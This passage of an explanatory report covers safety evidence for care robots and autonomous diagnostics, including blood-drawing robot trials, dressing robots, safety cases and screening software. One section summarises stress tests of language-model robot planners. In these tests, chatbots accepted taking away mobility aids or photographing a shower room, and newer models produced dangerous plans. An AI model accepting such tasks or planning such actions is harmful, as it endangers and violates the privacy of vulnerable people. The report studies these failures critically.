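Even a partly shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of having two monitors. Testing is unlikely to reveal a shared cause in time, because showing with 95% confidence that misses are rarer than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 dressings without a miss. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes in the design, such as a common power supply, a common computer, or a programming mistake copied into both monitors.

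In the dressing prototype, the 15-newton warning and the 35-newton stop both depend on the robot's force sensors. The wearer's reports of pain are slower but don't depend on those sensors, so they are a valuable second safeguard. However, a stroke can dull feeling in an arm, so this safeguard would be weaker for some of the intended users than it was for healthy volunteers.

### Why learned controllers resist proof

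The Hertfordshire team could translate the Care-O-bot's 31 rules because somebody had written them down, but a learned controller has no such list. Its developers train a neural network on examples, and its behaviour then depends on millions or billions of numbers set by that training. If its input is a camera image, there are far too many possible images to check, and nobody can define "the wearer is in pain" exactly in terms of pixels. Researchers can prove narrow statements about some networks, for example that a slight change to a particular image won't alter the output. Such a proof doesn't show that a robot will never pull on a painful arm, and it has to be redone when the network is retrained.

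Engineers can still include a learned component in a probabilistic model by treating it as a black box with a measured error rate. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) does this for a dressing robot that can judge the wearer's state with a quick program of medium accuracy or a slower one of high accuracy. The results depend on the measured error rate being accurate, and that rate may change with a new group of users.

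Language models are even harder to verify. Some robots use one as a planner, which breaks a request into steps and passes them to a lower-level controller. People can ask such a robot for anything, in any words, and the same request may produce a different plan the next time. Researchers have therefore tested these planners instead of trying to prove them safe.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested four chatbots available in December 2023 on 31 harmful tasks. The prompt described a robot with arms, a vision system and the means to talk to people. In one version of the prompt, each chatbot had to rate every task as acceptable or unacceptable. HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, rated ten of the tasks acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's CoPilot one.

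Taking mobility aids away from their users without permission was the only task that all four models accepted. The wording of a task made a large difference. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. In a separate test, an older OpenAI model chose sadness or pity as the robot's facial expression for people who were blind, mute or paralysed, and happiness or a neutral face for most others.

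No robot moved in this study, and the team ran each version of the prompt only once per chatbot. They also set a strict standard. They classed a model as unsafe after a single failure, and counted it as a failure if a chatbot rated a harmful task as feasible, although many harmful tasks are. The mobility-aid result is harder to dismiss. A nurse may move a walking frame into the corner several times a day to make room, so an instruction to move it can sound like tidying up. Whether this confines the person who uses it depends on whether they agreed and can get the frame back, which a filter that looks for harmful words would not detect.

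Newer models plan much better, but they still overlook many dangers. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. In one example, a person asks a robot to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table fulfils the request, but a safe plan puts it in a drawer. The researchers encoded each danger as a logical condition that the model was not shown, so a program could check every plan exactly without relying on another language model's output.

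On 1,044 difficult tasks, Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but between 28% and 29% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, did best, but nearly one in five of its workable plans triggered a danger, as did more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Zhang and colleagues also separated the ability to plan from the tendency to avoid danger, which they could measure even when a plan didn't work. Across the models, the share of tasks completed safely was close to the product of the two. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 produced workable plans for 52.5% of tasks and avoided danger in 52.0%, so the product predicts safe completion of about 27%. A related model less than a hundredth of the size produced workable plans for only 0.5% of tasks but avoided danger in 41.4%. Larger open models therefore completed more tasks safely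 mainly because more of their plans worked. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) similarly reports that size alone did not produce an understanding of physical safety on ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind test that draws on hospital injury records.

Every task in Zhang and colleagues' test contained a danger, so the percentages don't estimate how often a robot would cause harm in an ordinary day. Companies have since released newer models, which may do better, and a force cap beneath the planner would block some of the physical dangers. But the danger was a breach of privacy or social norms in 40% of the tasks that the models found hardest to do safely, compared with 18% of the easiest, and a force sensor can't detect such breaches. They would matter a great deal in a care home, where a robot may enter bedrooms and bathrooms.

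One proposed remedy is to have a second language model review the first one's plans, as in SAFER, a system described in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline*. This has the same problem as the shared sensor, because the reviewer may well miss what the planner missed. Four chatbots from four companies all accepted the removal of mobility aids. A fixed program like the one in Zhang and colleagues' test would not share that weakness, but it can only catch dangers that somebody has already written down, so it still depends on hazard analysis.

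### The safety case

A hospital considering a robot might receive a hazard table, a proof about some of the rules, a record of force tests and an error rate for the camera software. A safety case combines these into a structured argument that the robot is safe enough for a stated use and setting. It breaks this main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance asking makers of infusion pumps to submit a safety case.

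For a feeding robot, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to feed adults who can sit upright and swallow normally, in a care home's dining room, with a carer at the table. The accompanying table gives a rough sketch of the rest of the safety case.

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spoon never presses hard on the mouth | A force cap stops the arm, and a separate monitor backs it up | Bench tests of force and stopping time | Both safeguards read the same sensor |
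| Food arrives only when the resident is ready | The arm waits until a camera program detects an open mouth | Formal check of the waiting rule, and the program's error rate on residents | The program mistakes talking or yawning for readiness |
| The resident can refuse | Turning the head away stops the arm | Trials with residents | Some residents can barely turn their heads |
| Someone notices choking in time | The robot works only with a carer at the table | Timed drills at real mealtimes | The carer is also helping three other people |

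The University of York has developed two methods for building such cases. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a learned component, here the camera program. Developers first set measurable requirements for what the program must do to keep the robot safe. They then justify their choice of training data, train and test the program, and check that it still performs once installed in the robot. At each stage they write the matching part of the safety argument. For the feeding robot, they would have to explain, for instance, why they consider their training images to include enough people with tremors or without teeth.

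SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole machine in its surroundings. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts the method for trains. It describes eight stages that a team repeats as the design develops, and says the method suits complex settings that the developers know in advance. A team using SACE would study the dining room before setting requirements for the robot's arm. They would also have to decide what the robot does outside the conditions they planned for, such as when a resident slumps in the chair.

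*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases* lists confirmation bias among the criticisms of safety cases. People who set out to show that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous results in its favour. In the dressing trials, for example, an author who wanted to support the robot could stress that it freed 20 of 23 serious snags by itself. A sceptic would point out that three of those nine trials were abandoned, and might ask why the results include "escalated" snags at 16 newtons when the definition starts at 35.

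Defenders can reply that the bias exists even without a safety case, and that a written argument makes it easier to catch. If the evidence is a pile of test reports, a reviewer may never notice that nobody tested the robot on a resident with a stiff neck. A safety case puts the claim that residents can refuse next to its evidence, which makes the gap visible. This works only if someone looks for gaps. A team can require whoever writes the case to list what could undermine each claim, as in the last column of the table, and give the case to reviewers who did not help build the robot. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on those reviewers having the time and authority to reject a case.

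A safety case can also become outdated because the residents, staffing and software change. *ACCESS* (2024), which sets out a method for designing systems around their safety cases, argues that some assurance work has to move from development into use. For the feeding robot, the care home could log how often the camera program misjudges whether a resident is ready. If the error rate is higher than the one assumed in the safety case, the claim about readiness no longer holds, and staff should stop using the robot until its makers have revised the safety case or the robot.

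## Trials of robots that touch or pierce patients

A hazard table can list a missed vein as a risk, but measuring how often it happens requires trials on patients. Researchers have tested blood-drawing robots on thousands of people. Success is easy to count because each attempt takes a few minutes and either yields blood or doesn't. According to Rutgers' *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device*, the first such robot tested on people succeeded with 87% of 31 participants. The makers of newer machines report success rates of about 95%, though the denominator isn't always clear.

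### How Aletta draws blood

Aletta, from the Dutch company Vitestro, is a large stationary machine for drawing blood in outpatient clinics. Before each draw, a supervisor trained in taking blood loads a cartridge of labelled tubes. The patient lays an arm in the machine where a light indicates, and either the patient or the supervisor presses a button. Aletta then carries out every step of the draw by itself.

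The machine first shines near-infrared light on the arm to show veins close to the skin. It uses this picture to build a model of the arm and choose where the ultrasound probe should start. *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (Giesen, 2026) explains that near-infrared light alone would miss deeper veins, so the machine would have to exclude many patients with obesity. Ultrasound shows how deep a vein lies, how wide it is and which way it runs, and skin colour doesn't affect it. Doppler ultrasound then checks that blood in the vessel is flowing towards the heart, which shows that it is a vein and safe to pierce, rather than an artery.

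During the scan, Aletta sprays the skin with alcohol to disinfect it and help the ultrasound work. The machine applies a tourniquet, and if the vein's size, depth and direction meet its criteria, it inserts the needle. It fills the tubes, tips each one to mix the contents, withdraws the needle and puts on a bandage with controlled pressure. The whole draw takes about two and a half minutes. In a small percentage of cases, staff add pressure by hand afterwards, according to The Medical Futurist's *What Really Happens When a Robot Draws Your Blood*.

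If Aletta finds no suitable vein, it doesn't attempt a draw, and a phlebotomist takes over. If the patient moves too much during the draw, the needle detaches automatically and the draw stops, according to the FDA. Other sensors can pause the procedure and alert the supervisor. Stopping is simpler for Aletta than for MammoBot or a dressing robot, because an interrupted draw leaves the patient with a small wound rather than a trapped arm or a sudden loss of support. But someone still has to look after the wound, and a patient who moved because she was fainting needs help quickly.

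Much of the supervisor's remaining work concerns the tubes. They have to be in the right order, because additives from one can contaminate the next and distort its result, and the supervisor checks afterwards that each is full enough. Albert (2025) reported that Aletta was not yet connected to hospitals' laboratory computer systems, which could confirm the order of the tubes and the patient's identity. Vitestro planned to add this connection. Gregory Retzinger, who directs clinical pathology services at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, said that mislabelled or misplaced samples were uncommon but could cause real problems. Blood drawn correctly into a tube labelled with another patient's name could lead to a wrong diagnosis, but a trial that measures only successful needle insertions and bruising would count that draw as a success.

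### The ADOPT trial

The main published evidence on Aletta comes from the ADOPT trial, which took place in the outpatient blood-drawing departments of three Dutch hospitals and was published in *Clinical Chemistry* in 2026. Vitestro (2026) announced that the first needle insertion succeeded in 94.5% of 1,633 patients. The rate was 92.7% among people who described their veins as difficult, 93.4% among older patients and 97.4% among those with a body mass index above 30.

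About ten people (0.6%) had an adverse event, all of which the investigators classed as mild. These included minor bruising and vasovagal reactions (faintness caused by a drop in blood pressure), according to The Pathologist's *Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care* (2026). Only 0.3% of samples showed haemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells, which is a leading reason laboratories reject samples. Nine in ten of the patients surveyed said the robotic draw hurt no more than a manual one.

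Vitestro funded the trial. Giesen, the first author, is the company's chief medical officer and designed the study, and several other authors are employees or hold shares, as Dark Daily (2026) noted. MedTech Dive reported that Mayo Clinic, which tested patients' willingness to use Aletta for the same paper, has invested in Vitestro. These interests could have influenced decisions about whom to enrol, which events to call mild and what to compare the results with, though they could not easily have changed whether blood flowed into a tube.

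The trial had no comparison group. According to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), the investigators compared Aletta with published rates of 93% to 97% for trained American phlebotomists, not with phlebotomists in the same departments. At Northwestern Memorial, Retzinger put his staff's rate at about 92%. Aletta's 94.5% is a good result if the patients were similar, but the robot had already turned some patients away.

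### Success per patient who arrives

According to epocrates, Aletta scanned 1,743 patients and found no suitable vein in 110 of them, or about 6%. That left the 1,633 in whom it inserted a needle, of whom 94.5%, or about 1,543, had a successful first draw. Success per patient scanned was therefore

1,543 / 1,743 = 88.5%

Out of 1,000 patients who put an arm in the machine, about 885 would have a successful blood draw, 63 would go to a phlebotomist without being pierced, and 52 would be pierced without success. At a clinic where the machine did not attempt a draw on 10% of patients, the overall success rate would fall to about 85% (0.90 × 94.5%), even if the robot succeeded just as often with the patients it pierced.

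Turning away patients with no visible vein is sensible, since they lose only a few minutes and avoid a pointless needle. But it makes Aletta harder to compare with human staff, especially for patients with difficult veins. Epocrates gives a typical manual success rate of 75% to 85% for this group, well below Aletta's 92.7%. If Aletta had turned away a hypothetical 15% of these patients, its success rate across the whole group would be about 79%, in the middle of the manual range. Phlebotomists presumably pass some patients to a colleague too, so the published manual rates may also leave some patients out.

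*Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* (2023), the trial's public registration, excluded people who were pregnant, who could not follow instructions because of a mental disability, or who could not use the machine because of a physical one, such as severely contracted joints. It also excluded arms with paralysis, swelling, extensive scarring or a tattoo at the elbow, but patients with one suitable arm could still take part. Many care home residents would fall into one of these groups. The 88.5% rate therefore applies to outpatients who could sit at the machine and had agreed to try it.

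The definition of success also varied between phases of the trial. The ADOPT registration counted any flow of blood into the tubes at the first attempt as success in the early phases, but required all the tubes to be full enough for testing in the last phase. *Vitestro’s robotic blood drawing device meets trial endpoints* (Deswal, 2024) reported a 95% success rate from the pivotal phase, for which the registration set the easier standard and planned only 374 participants. Two success rates near 95% from the same trial may therefore measure different outcomes.

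Earlier results that Vitestro presented at conferences differed from the published ones. Figures from 2025 showed 99% success in people with difficult veins and a haemolysis rate below 0.1%, compared with 92.7% and 0.3% in the paper. They also included no adverse events related to the device. Infobae's *Un robot revoluciona la extracción de sangre* (2026) cites a rate of 1.3% for mild adverse events from data presented in 2024. There may be nothing improper in these differences, because percentages from small groups are unstable and "related to the device" is a narrower category than all adverse events, but they are a good reason to wait for complete results.

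### Two Chinese robots

*Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* describes a larger study of a Chinese robot, MagicNurse. It started with 6,255 patients who were willing to let the robot draw their blood. Staff excluded 164 because of tattoos or scars, 75 changed their minds, and the robot rejected 50. It pierced the remaining 5,966 and succeeded with 5,628.

| | Aletta | MagicNurse |
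|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start of the count | 1,743 scanned | 6,255 willing |
| Patients lost before the needle | 110 | 289 |
| Patients pierced | 1,633 | 5,966 |
| Success per patient pierced | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Success per patient at the start | 88.5% | 90.0% |

MagicNurse does slightly better in the last row, even though its count starts earlier and includes people with unsuitable skin. Aletta rejected about 6% of the patients it scanned, while MagicNurse rejected fewer than 1% of those who reached it. The Dutch patients may have had harder veins, or Vitestro may have set stricter criteria. It is unclear from the two studies which explanation is right, because no patient tried both machines.

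The figure of 95% appears so often in this field that it is not very informative by itself. The review *Intelligent blood collection robot* reports it for both MagicNurse's early tests on volunteers and a newer robot that had drawn blood from the tails of white rats.

In April 2025, a hospital laboratory in Zoucheng, in eastern China, compared a robot called the MNS R600 with two of its own nurses. Each participant was to give blood both ways within five minutes. This paired design controls for differences between patients, which ADOPT's comparison with published rates could not do. The robot succeeded at the first attempt with 60 of 63 healthy adults (95.2%), and the nurses succeeded every time. The robot was also slower, with a median of 135 seconds against 65.

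Because the trial included only 63 people, the robot's true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 87% to 99%. The range for ADOPT is much narrower, about 93% to 96%. The nurses' perfect record may overstate their success, because they may never have tried the three people on whom the robot failed. The team had told participants that nobody would draw their blood by hand if the robot failed. The survey of pain and preferences may have favoured the robot, since it covered only the 60 people with whom the robot had succeeded.

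The pairing was most useful for comparing the samples. The robot's tubes for clotting tests held about 2.6 millilitres of blood and the nurses' about 2.4, against a target of 2.7. Too little blood leaves too much anticoagulant in the mixture. The robot mixed every tube six times, while the nurses mixed theirs three or four times. One measure of clotting time averaged 12.4 seconds in the robot's samples and 12.6 in the nurses', a difference that was statistically significant but within the limits Chinese standards allow.

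The robot used a needle 0.8 millimetres wide and the nurses used one 0.7 millimetres wide, so the team could not tell how much of any difference between the samples came from the robot. The signs of cell damage also conflicted. Potassium and the enzyme LDH both leak from broken blood cells, but potassium was higher in the robot's samples and LDH was higher in the nurses'. *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration*, a survey of nursing robots, reports a similar pattern for MagicNurse, whose samples differed from manually drawn ones on 11 measures, though the differences did not affect diagnosis.

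### What the FDA authorised

On 19 August 2026, the FDA authorised Aletta as the first standalone robot that can draw blood from a patient's arm without hands-on operation. The authorisation covers adults in outpatient settings. Someone trained in phlebotomy must supervise the robot and may supervise up to three at once. A trained professional must clean each robot between patients.

The agency based its decision on clinical data in which Aletta's success rates were comparable to or better than those of trained phlebotomists "when it proceeds with a stick", the same condition that separates 94.5% from 88.5%. The agency also stated that the data covered people with difficult veins, different skin tones and varying states of health, and that device-related adverse events were uncommon and mild. As epocrates noted the day after the authorisation, nobody had yet published the data the agency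 reviewed, so outsiders can't check how many people were in each group.

Aletta went through the De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. FDA's device database, *TPLC*, now lists robotic blood collection as a separate device type in the middle of three risk classes. The definition includes robots that only find the vein or aim the needle, as well as those that do the whole job autonomously. MedTech Dive reported that later makers can use the 510(k) route if they meet the testing and labelling requirements FDA set in its Aletta decision. In that route, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The standard of evidence for Aletta could therefore influence what hospitals know about later devices.

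In July 2025, Vitestro hoped to start an American study in early 2027, led by Brooke Katzman of Mayo Clinic, who co-wrote the ADOPT paper. The first phase would compare robotic and manual samples from the same healthy participants, much as the Zoucheng laboratory did. In the second, the robot would draw blood from patients whose doctors had ordered tests. Katzman expected to assign one supervisor to each machine because staff would also have to obtain consent. A good result would therefore not show whether one person can watch three machines, the arrangement that the agency allows and Vitestro has in mind for busy clinics.

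### Dressing people who move

Patients are asked to keep still for a blood draw, but a dressing robot has to cope with someone who moves. The new method that Hao and colleagues tested covered 85% of the whole arm on average, but only 74% of the upper arm. Neither average shows how many sleeves reached the shoulder, where the researchers considered the task complete. An average of 85% could mean that most sleeves reached the shoulder and a few stuck at the elbow, or that nearly all of them stopped a little short.

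The team first trained the robot's controller in a simulation where the person's arms never moved, because available simulators handled cloth on a moving body badly. The controller then dressed eight volunteers, 192 times in all, and the team used the recordings to retrain it with force readings as well as camera images. A sudden increase in force can indicate a bent elbow that the sleeve hides from the camera.

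For the main trial, the team recruited 12 other people and compared the retrained controller with two alternatives. One was the original controller, which used only the camera. The other predicted the force of each possible movement and ruled out those that would pull too hard. Each participant performed seven arm motions in each of two long-sleeved garments with the retrained controller, but only two motions per garment with each alternative, to limit fatigue. The direct comparison therefore covers 48 trials of each method. Four of the seven motions and both garments were new to the robot.

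After each trial, participants rated four statements on a seven-point scale: that the robot had got the garment on, that its force was appropriate, that the process was comfortable, and that it handled their movements. The new method averaged about six ("agree") on all four. The alternatives had median scores of four ("neutral") or five ("somewhat agree"). The controller that ruled out hard pulls could not predict force well when the arm's next movement was unknown.

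The trial doesn't show whether this carries over to people who need help with dressing. It used large arm movements to stand in for tremors, muscle spasms and shifts of posture. Participants copied six of the seven motions from a video and improvised the last. Because they were moving voluntarily, they could probably also relax the arm when the sleeve caught, which a person with real spasticity may not be able to do.

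The trial also left out the start of dressing. The robot was already holding the garment, each participant's arm began within the robot's reach, and most of the movement came after the arm was partly in the sleeve. Getting a stiff or clenched hand into the opening may well be harder than anything the robot had to do.

In simulation, with 1,680 tests per method, the new method covered 64% of the upper arm on average, compared with 36% for the camera alone. It covered only 35% when the simulated person reached up to scratch their head. Simulated cloth behaves differently from real cloth, so these percentages don't predict results on people, but they do suggest which movements a trial on patients should include.

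### Harms too rare for a trial to show

ADOPT measured Aletta's success rate to within about one percentage point, but it says much less about serious injuries, such as lasting damage to a nerve. All the adverse events were mild, so the investigators recorded no serious ones. If the true chance of a serious event is p per draw, the chance of seeing none in n draws is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest value of p still reasonably compatible with seeing no serious events is the one that gives a 5% chance of seeing none. For large n, it is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the 1,633 patients Aletta actually pierced, the limit is 3/1,633, or about 0.18%, which is roughly one serious event in every 540 draws.

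Mayo Clinic's main outpatient centre sees about 1,000 patients a day. If a centre of that size used robots for every draw, and serious injuries occurred at the limit, nearly two patients would be seriously injured each day. The trial alone could not rule out that rate, but nobody expects Aletta to be that dangerous, and the physics of a thin needle in a superficial vein is a better reason for confidence than the trial. To show that serious events are rarer than one in 10,000, the investigators would need about 30,000 draws without one. The 2023 registration planned 8,744 participants for the last phase, which would lower the limit to about one in 2,900 if no serious events occurred.

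The rule also assumes that the investigators would have noticed every serious event. The ADOPT registration specifies passive follow-up for seven days, which generally means that staff wait for patients to report problems. A patient whose hand went numb two days after the draw might have gone to her family doctor and never told the hospital. Vitestro had counted more than 6,000 draws by July 2025, but adding these to the calculation would be a mistake unless someone had followed up those patients too.

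Another assumption is that the machine stays the same. Vitestro kept improving Aletta during ADOPT, for example by automating the tourniquet, and is now developing a new model. If a change affects how the needle enters the arm, the earlier blood draws may be weak evidence of the new version's risk.

Trial counts are even harder to interpret when the same few people take part repeatedly. A feeding robot that served ten residents three meals a day, with 40 spoonfuls at each meal, would deliver 30,000 spoonfuls in 25 days. If nobody choked, that would be reassuring for those ten residents, but it would be weak evidence of safety for an eleventh who swallows differently. The 264 dressing trials have the same limitation because they involved only 12 people. If the robot's movements hurt one wearer in five, a group of 12 would still have about a 7% chance of including nobody who would be hurt.

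A single failure by a robot that lifts people could break a hip. In a care home with 20 residents who each need four lifts a day, a robot that dropped someone once in 10,000 lifts would do so about three times a year. A trial would need a year of lifts in that home without a drop to show a lower rate, and someone would have to stand beside the robot during every lift, ready to catch the resident.

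The supervisor's presence also affects what the trial measures. When a supervisor reaches a fainting patient in time, the investigators record a mild adverse event. If the same patient fainted with nobody in the room, she might slide off the chair and hit her head. The 0.6% rate in ADOPT therefore applies to the robot with a supervisor present, and even 30,000 supervised draws could not show how often patients would be harmed without one.

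## Trials of diagnostics that report or act without a clinician

Unlike a robot's failure to draw blood, a wrong diagnosis can't be recognized from the result alone, so researchers have to compare each result with that of a better test. They count missed cases and false positives to calculate sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears.

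A patient holding a result wants to know how likely it is to be right. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. Both depend on prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the people who take the test:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

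Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, and 100 of them have the disease. The test finds 87 and misses 13. It also wrongly flags 81 (9%) of the 900 healthy people, so about half of its positive results are wrong. If only ten of the 1,000 have the disease, roughly ten in every 11 positive results from the same test are wrong.

| Per 1,000 people tested | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
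|---|---|---|
| Found | 87 | about 9 |
| Missed | 13 | about 1 |
| False alarms | 81 | 89 |
| Positive results that are right | 52% | 9% |
| Negative results that are right | 98.4% | 99.9% |

This matters when a test moves from the clinic to the home, because people referred by a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who test themselves out of curiosity. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026), a British company whose skin cancer software the NHS uses, announced a version that works autonomously from an ordinary smartphone. If people use it on moles that no doctor was worried about, a larger share of its warnings will be false, even if the software is as accurate as before. A larger share of its reassurances will be correct, but mainly because so few of these people have cancer.

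### Retinal screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, a program the FDA authorised that year, on people with diabetes at ten primary care offices. Abràmoff founded the company that makes it. Ordinary office staff photographed the participants' retinas after four hours of training. For the reference standard, expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them.

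Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them. It correctly gave negative results for 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, the sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%, against targets of 85% and 82.5%. IDx-DR detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

By the raw counts, 73% of the positive results were correct, a much higher share than in the worked example. The share was higher because almost a quarter of these participants had the disease, partly because the team had recruited extra people whose blood sugar was, on average, worse controlled. A clinic with healthier patients should expect a lower figure.

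IDx-DR checks the quality of each photograph before grading it. If the pictures aren't good enough, the operator tries again, and the system may recommend drops to widen the pupil, which nearly a quarter of participants needed. 33 people still got no result, and ten of them had the disease. The reported sensitivity of 87.2% leaves those ten out. Counting them as missed would lower the observed sensitivity to 83% (173 of 208). Whether that is fair depends on what the office does next, because a patient told to come back another day may not return, while one sent straight to an eye specialist loses little.

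The researchers could not analyse 73 people, 40 of them because they lacked a completed reference grading. This group differed systematically from those analysed. About 48% had a cloudy lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the excluded group and 28% of those analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues reported no significant difference by race, but a standard comparison of the two percentages for Black participants suggests that chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 trials.

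The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR is in more than 1,000 clinics, by its manufacturer's count. Its accuracy depends partly on which definition of the disease is used. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch evaluation in which three specialists graded the same patients on two recognised scales. IDx-DR's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 91% by one scale and 68% by the other.

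*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports more recent results for a program called DAIRET, used on 1,051 patients whom a diabetes service screened between April and December 2025. An ophthalmologist graded the same photographs without knowing the program's results. DAIRET flagged all 25 patients who needed referral, but it also flagged 246 who did not, so only about one referral in 11 would have been necessary. With just 25 cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. None of the 25 had severe disease, so the study provides little evidence of how well DAIRET detects it.

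*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study in the Indian city of Moga, compared an AI program with human graders. The graders judged 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade, often because of cataracts. The program rejected only four and returned a result for nearly all the others. Although rejecting too many photographs wastes people's time, accepting blurred ones may give someone false reassurance. The program also detected only 26.5% of eyes with swelling at the centre of the retina, which can damage sight even when the rest of the retina looks fairly healthy.

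A negative result also covers only the disease the program was built to find. In the 2018 trial, six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, received a negative result. Each result was correct for diabetic eye disease, but a patient could easily take it to mean that her eyes were fine.

### Skin cancer in the NHS

DERM, a program made by Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions after a family doctor has made an urgent referral for suspected cancer. A healthcare assistant, nurse or photographer takes a picture through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. DERM assigns the lesion to one of seven types, choosing the most serious if the lesion has features of more than one. A dermatologist reviews any lesion it labels as cancer or pre-cancer. If DERM labels the lesion benign, it can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway, with advice to seek help if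 the lesion changes.

In May 2025, NICE, England's health technology assessor, recommended DERM for three years while researchers collected more evidence. Its guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), asks hospitals to monitor DERM's accuracy and to have a professional review every result for people with black or brown skin. NICE left those recommendations unchanged in March 2026. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider starting with a second read by a clinician and to switch to autonomous use once staff are confident in the process. In October 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that DERM was going live across the region's 18 trusts.

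The company says that DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. This figure is a negative predictive value, and it is high mostly because few referred patients have cancer. According to NICE, only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so discharging patients at random would be right 94% of the time. Among 1,000 referrals with 60 cancers, a sensitivity of 97% (the company's figure from NHS use) means about two missed cancers. The company's economic model assumes a specificity of 42%, so DERM would clear about 395 of the 940 harmless lesions. Of the 397 patients discharged, about two, or one in 200, would have cancer, which is consistent with the claimed 99.5%.

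Skin Analytics deserves credit for publishing its monitoring results. Its *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports a sensitivity of 97% for melanoma, based on 1,889 cases between December 2023 and November 2025. The company produced these figures itself, and they depend on it learning the final diagnosis. NICE examined an earlier batch of 85,955 lesions, of which only 27,747 came from hospital use of a recent version and had an outcome the company could use to calculate sensitivity.

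NHS clinicians without a company co-author have published a smaller study. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their hospital service in north-west England, from November 2024. DERM could not analyse the pictures of 208 lesions, or 17%, and an independent dermatologist reviewed those instead. (The service had already kept back lesions that DERM isn't meant to assess, such as those on palms, soles or tattooed skin. Nationally, about a quarter of lesions are ineligible.)

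At this hospital, a dermatologist also checked every patient whom DERM proposed to discharge. Among 311 reviewed cases in which DERM had suggested a diagnosis, these checks led to the discovery of four cancers that it had classified as benign. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread. The resulting rate of 1.3% is more than twice what the company's claim implies, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 3.3%, so the study does not refute the claim. The study could also have missed cancers, because the 231 patients whom the reviewers discharged did not have biopsies.

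Earnshaw and colleagues also compared DERM with dermatologists on biopsied lesions. DERM had higher sensitivity (95.3% against 88.5%) but lower specificity (21% against 61%). Its negative predictive value on these lesions was 85%, far below 99.5%, because a doctor had already judged them suspicious enough to biopsy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dermatologists, because they had ordered all the biopsies, even when they listed something harmless as the most likely diagnosis.

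The largest published account of autonomous use is still a conference presentation. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues followed 8,391 patients at two hospitals where software discharged benign cases without clinician review. When asked, 86% consented to an autonomous decision. After exclusions, the software discharged 31% of patients at one hospital and 25% at the other. The team described false negatives as rare and found no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up. The length of that follow-up matters because a discharged patient with a slow-growing cancer may not return for months. Thomas had previously published results on DERM with Skin Analytics staff, and a cosmetics company partly funded the new study.

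### Normal chest X-rays

Radiologists spend much of their time confirming that nothing is wrong, and the UK has too few of them. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, estimate that about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. They examined whether software could report normal X-rays by itself. The Lithuanian company Oxipit already has European certification for a program that does this, but UK medical radiation rules still require a person to sign off each report.

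For safety, developers set such software to report an X-ray as normal only when the estimated chance of an abnormality is very low. In the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, this gave sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28% to 67%. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, the software would miss about one of them and correctly report 252 to 603 X-rays as normal. The amount of time radiologists would save is therefore quite uncertain, although the miss rate looks settled.

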